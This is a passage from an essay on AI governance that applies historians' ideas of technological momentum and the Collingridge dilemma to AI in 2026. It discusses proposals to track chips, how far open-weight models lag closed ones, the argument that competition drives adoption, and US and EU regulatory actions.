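The infrastructure AI inherited has little to do with how AI behaves. A power station can supply an aluminium works as easily as a data centre. The data centre can run a model that refuses a request or one that complies, so changing a model's behaviour doesn't require anyone to scrap a building. Companies also replace their models often. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI credited GPT-5.4 with record use, and by the end of September it was presenting GPT-6 Astra. Each new model gives its developer a chance to change the design during work it would be doing anyway.

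The equipment probably does influence design in one respect, because a company with a vast stock of AI processors, like BASF with its high-pressure apparatus, has a reason to prefer methods that use a lot of computing and to neglect cheaper ones that would leave the processors idle. By late 2026, the amount of computing devoted to AI was already hard to reduce, and the pace of research was becoming hard to slow. The behaviour of particular models and many of their uses were still fairly easy to change.

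### Measuring momentum before the outcome is known

Critics have long complained that the concepts used by historians of technology explain old decisions but are little help with new ones. The political theorist Langdon Winner made this complaint about twenty-five years ago, and the historian G. Pascal Zachary revives it for AI in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026). Zachary's example is an October 2025 video by the American senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders wants a 32-hour working week and higher taxes on the rich to soften the effects of AI, but he describes AI itself as a force that acts on society with nobody in charge. Almost every influential person who talks about AI seems to share this view, which most scholars of technology reject.

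Winner, whom Zachary quotes at length, thought the scholars were partly to blame. He wrote that their theories were good for "reconstructing choices that have already been made" but seemed "distinctly impotent" when it came to present ones. He was criticising constructivist ideas such as interpretive flexibility, which holds that different groups can see different things in the same device, as cyclists did in the early bicycle. He did not mention momentum. Zachary suggests paying more attention to the constraints that technological systems impose, as Hughes did. But Hughes also worked with hindsight, so Winner's complaint applies to him too.

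Measuring AI's momentum now would let researchers test Hughes's theory later. An accountant could estimate how much of a data centre's price its owner would recover by selling the processors or renting them out for other computing if demand for AI collapsed. A business could switch off its AI tools for a week and record which tasks stopped and how long it took to restore the old methods. Researchers could count the jobs and contracts that AI brings to each legislator's district. If owners could recover most of their money and businesses coped well without the tools, AI would have little momentum, even with a billion users. If the measurements showed strong momentum but governments later redirected AI easily, that would be evidence against Hughes's thesis.

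Hughes never gave a threshold for velocity, but Anthropic has set one for AI progress. According to Cotra, the company's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities advancing, or being expected to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already passed this threshold.

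A numerical threshold can still leave room for disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Winner complained that scholars had the wrong concepts for judging a technology in the present. With AI, access to evidence is at least as large a problem, because Anthropic also decided how much of the evidence the public could read.

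## When and by what means AI can still be steered

The case for acting early on a new technology long predates the current debate about AI. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, wrote that "the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" a society introduces an instrument or system. Equipment, investment and habit then fix the early choices, and the original flexibility is lost "for all practical purposes". One of his examples is the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which suited only large farms, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. An estimated 32,000 jobs had already disappeared by the time lawyers for farmworkers sued the university.

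Another example in the same essay suggests that Winner put his claim too strongly. In the 1970s, disabled Americans campaigned against buses, buildings and pavements that they could not use, and designers began to rebuild these old systems. This fits better with Hughes's weaker claim that redirecting a system becomes harder but never impossible.

The British historian of science David Collingridge identified a further difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma. As Chesterman summarises it, a technology is easy to control in its early stages, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify slowing it down. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become costly. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people build it into products, deploy it widely and embed it in social and economic life. A system gains momentum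 through the same steps, so a government that waits to learn more loses some of its control.

Hughes's theory offers a partial way out of the dilemma, because resistance builds up in different parts of a system at different times. A government can study how businesses use today's models and apply what it learns to data centres not yet built. Hughes said little about the problem of knowledge, but his London case illustrates it well. When Parliament passed its first electricity act in 1882, the industry was so young that legislators could have arranged it almost as they liked. But the large turbine stations that later made Chicago's power cheap did not yet exist, so nobody could have calculated the cost of keeping to parish boundaries.

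Early decisions also depend on who informs the people making them. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, choosing early hearings because of Winner's claim. Most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry. Leach argues that they made some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. Legislators may have many options at this stage and hear about only a few of them.

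### How governments could lose control of AI

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to. Barnett starts from a plan in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that undermined the ban. Other countries would verify these measures, and people could keep using existing models. The plan focuses on training because a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train a leading model but only a few to run it.

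The plan depends on knowing where the chips are. Tracking them is still feasible because most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. But smugglers move chips without leaving records, and smaller countries are rapidly acquiring more of them. Even if governments could account for 95 per cent of the world's chips, the remaining 5 per cent might be enough for a dangerous training run.

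Better algorithms would weaken the plan even if no more chips went missing. Estimates suggest they cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. At the slow rate, a developer could train an equally capable one in the same time with about 400 chips five years from now. At the fast rate, fewer than 30 chips would be enough after two years. Governments would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single computers.

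Barnett also thinks that a dangerous model creates a lasting problem once it is trained, even if the developer never releases it. The weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training normally leaves many copies on different chips. A government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a catastrophically harmful one. By that definition, dangerous models may already exist, since METR tentatively credited AI with most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

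Nobody can say where the point of no return lies. Researchers don't know how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before they train it. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before the evidence is clear, and proposes five measures:

- locate existing chips, build tamper-resistant location reporting into new ones, and encourage small customers to rent computing remotely instead of buying chips
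- keep chip manufacturing concentrated, partly through export controls on the equipment
- develop ways to check what a chip is being used for without revealing everything it does
- require companies to report capabilities and incidents, protect whistleblowers, and perhaps station inspectors at the companies
- begin exchanging information with rival countries, above all between the United States and China

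An argument from an unknown threshold supports acting now in any year, whether the threshold is a decade away or has already passed. It is a good reason to take precautions that require little sacrifice, which is how Barnett presents these measures, but it doesn't establish how large a sacrifice a government should make. The measures matter most for governments that want strong assurance about what others are training. Barnett accepts that they are less relevant to regulation through legal liability or company safety reports.

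### Releases that nobody can recall

Barnett and Hughes both describe the closing of a governance window, the period in which a given kind of steering is still feasible for some actor. In Hughes's cases, the window closes because more and more people would lose by a change. In the cases that worry Barnett most, it closes because the thing a government wanted to control has spread beyond its reach. Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as "difficult" to reverse and the political influence of AI companies as "reversible", but the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. EBASCO's history supports this distinction. Congress could break up a powerful holding company once the public had turned against it, but public opposition would not remove copies of a released model from thousands of private computers.

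Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, make this kind of closure a practical concern. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. The release of an open-weight model is therefore irreversible from the first day, when the model may have few users, no factories built around it and no political allies, and so hardly any momentum in Hughes's sense.

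The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Public tests may overstate open models' abilities if developers tune the models to the questions.

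A government that discovers a dangerous ability in a newly released closed model has roughly three to ten months before an open-weight model has it too. That may be enough time to patch vulnerable software, but it is not enough to negotiate a treaty. The government would have longer if it could examine closed models before their release.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that nonphysical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones. This supports Barnett's emphasis on chips. It also means that the old, entrenched part of the AI system is the easiest to monitor, while control over the newest models can be lost in an afternoon.

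### Competition as a rival explanation

Allan Dafoe, who studied technological determinism as an academic and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has a different explanation of why societies lose their freedom to choose. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that technology only opens the door and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". A society can ignore a technology until a rival uses it to gain an advantage, but then it has to adopt the technology too or risk losing its resources to the rival.

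Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa regime, the government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and by his account the technology was largely forgotten for about two hundred years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan's new rulers set out to learn everything they could about Western industry. Japan kept its freedom to choose until a stronger power challenged it, and the age of a technological system explains little of that change.

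Dafoe also uses Hughes's British electricity case. He says local supply eventually became too expensive and the country adopted a national grid. He dates the change to the Second World War, although Parliament had authorised the grid in 1926. More generally, he suspects that people exaggerate path dependence, because the technology that won was often the more practical one.

The limited spread of nuclear weapons is a problem for this account. President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, although dozens could have, and South Africa gave its arsenal up. Rivalry was intense, yet treaties, monitoring and shared norms seem to have kept many countries from acquiring them. Dafoe could reply that some of these countries felt less pressure because a nuclear ally protected them. Restraint was also easier than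 it would be with AI, because inspectors could look for uranium and plutonium, whereas a copied model leaves much less to find.

American utilities of the 1920s are better evidence for Hughes. They generally did not compete for the same households, but the holding companies that controlled them were still very hard to redirect. AI in 2026 can't settle the question, because its companies are both facing fierce competition and accumulating commitments. When Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down, his rivals, his investors or both may have been holding him back.

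A verified agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development would be a much better test. It would remove much of the competitive pressure while leaving the data centres, loans and customers in place. If the companies then slowed down with little resistance, competition had been the main obstacle. If lenders, customers and employees fought the agreement, Hughes would have the better explanation. On a smaller scale, researchers could compare a safety rule that binds every company in a market with a similar rule that binds only one.

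The answer affects what governments should do. If Dafoe is right, a country that restrains its own companies early gains little unless its rivals do the same, but a joint agreement could work even if it came late. If Hughes is right, that agreement becomes harder to reach with each newly financed data centre. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, treated competition as one of several causes of inflexibility, along with entrenched positions, long lead times and scale. That seems the safest assumption for AI, since competition is also one reason companies build so much so quickly.

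### What governments tried in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that provided for a voluntary review framework for frontier models and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic to impose what the Brennan Center (2026) calls a ban on foreigners using the new Claude Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models and restored them on July 1, according to an October account in Lawfare.

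The government had stopped the sale of a leading AI product almost at once, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody is in charge of AI. The order affected who could use two models for nineteen days, but it did not change AI's direction. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the decision apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, rather than a formal test or agreed threshold. Developers therefore learned that the government could interrupt a release, but not what they would have to change to avoid it.

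The government also lacked a suitable law. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export law is a strained fit, and a Biden administration rule would have created a control category for model weights. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, about a year before it might have been useful. Governments can evidently lose a means of control through their own decisions, without pressure from a mature industry.

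Later US interventions also concerned access. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under government pressure, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of vetted organisations. In early August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary in name only. If the framework contains technical standards, it may already influence how companies design models, but outsiders cannot check.

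The European Union has powers that could affect design more directly. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. A company that expects repeated evaluations has a reason to change its next model, while a single interruption mainly gives it a reason to wait. After four months, however, the powers had not led to any known change of direction. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission was only preparing to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

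A US rule that took effect on November 19 limits who can use computing power by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had used such centres abroad to get around limits on importing chips. The Business Times reported that one of them, Moonshot, which makes the open Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely. By slowing a competitor, the rule might widen the gap between open and closed models and give governments more warning, but it would not make any model safer.

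The rule is also in tension with Barnett's proposals. Barnett wants small customers to rent computing remotely, because rented chips stay in large data centres where governments can find them. If Chinese companies can't rent, they have more reason to smuggle chips or to support factories outside American control. The rule could therefore make AI harder to monitor later, even if it slows AI this year.

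### Early rules and reversible ones

Governments that act when they know least may make their mistakes permanent. London's electricity acts did roughly that. The American law on atomic energy after the Second World War did too, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology. The law made categories of nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced them, and gave the government a monopoly on the material needed for reactors. Officials used secrecy against critics, scientists could not pursue legitimate research, and the Soviet Union built its own bombs anyway. Congress amended several provisions in 1954 to encourage private nuclear power, with mixed results.

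Early binding rules worked much better for recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. Biologists called for a voluntary pause in the 1970s, and federal guidelines followed in June 1976. That autumn, a local board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, met twice a week and heard Harvard and MIT scientists explain their experiments. Residents called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, and in February 1977 the city adopted an ordinance with stricter requirements than the federal guidelines. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

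Both sets of rules were early and binding, but they had opposite effects on knowledge. Nuclear secrecy reduced the number of people who could notice that the rules were wrong. In Cambridge, regulators learned about the technology from public hearings before they wrote the ordinance, and they could keep learning from inspections afterwards. Rules like Cambridge's ease the Collingridge dilemma because they let a government learn about a technology before everyone depends on it.

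Waiting can also let a mistake spread. American courts largely kept the polygraph, or lie detector, out of criminal trials from the 1920s. Employers faced no comparable national limit for decades, although some states restricted their use of it. By 1983 employers were giving more than a million polygraph tests a year in hiring, despite limited scientific evidence that the tests worked. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them.

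Collingridge's answer was to favour decisions that people can reverse and correct, rather than rely on better predictions. For AI, this favours delaying a release when the risk is unclear. If the delay turns out to be unnecessary, the developer loses some months of sales and users lose some months of benefits, but the developer can still release the model. If an open release turns out to be dangerous, the developer cannot undo it. Delay still has drawbacks, and Stratfor warns that American limits could help Chinese competitors.

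One drawback of reversibility is that opponents can reverse a good rule as easily as a bad one. The control category for model weights disappeared before anyone could use it. Barnett wants location reporting on chips to be always on and tamper-resistant for a similar reason, but a system that nobody can switch off is not very reversible. The James Madison Institute objects that any regulatory choke point will become "a tool of political power" for later administrations. A partial solution is to make the equipment durable but the authority to use it temporary. For example, chips could report their location permanently, while a legislature would have to renew the power to act on the reports every few years.

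Hughes's snap-back warning applies to safeguards inside the models. With every new model, a developer decides again whether to keep a safeguard that costs it sales. Its investors expect rapid growth, and its customers may prefer a model that refuses less. A safeguard is more likely to last if people outside the company also want it. Governments could require it in the models they buy, lenders could make it a condition of financing a data centre, and courts could hold a company liable for removing it. A developer that could lose a large public contract would have a reason to keep the safeguard in its next model.
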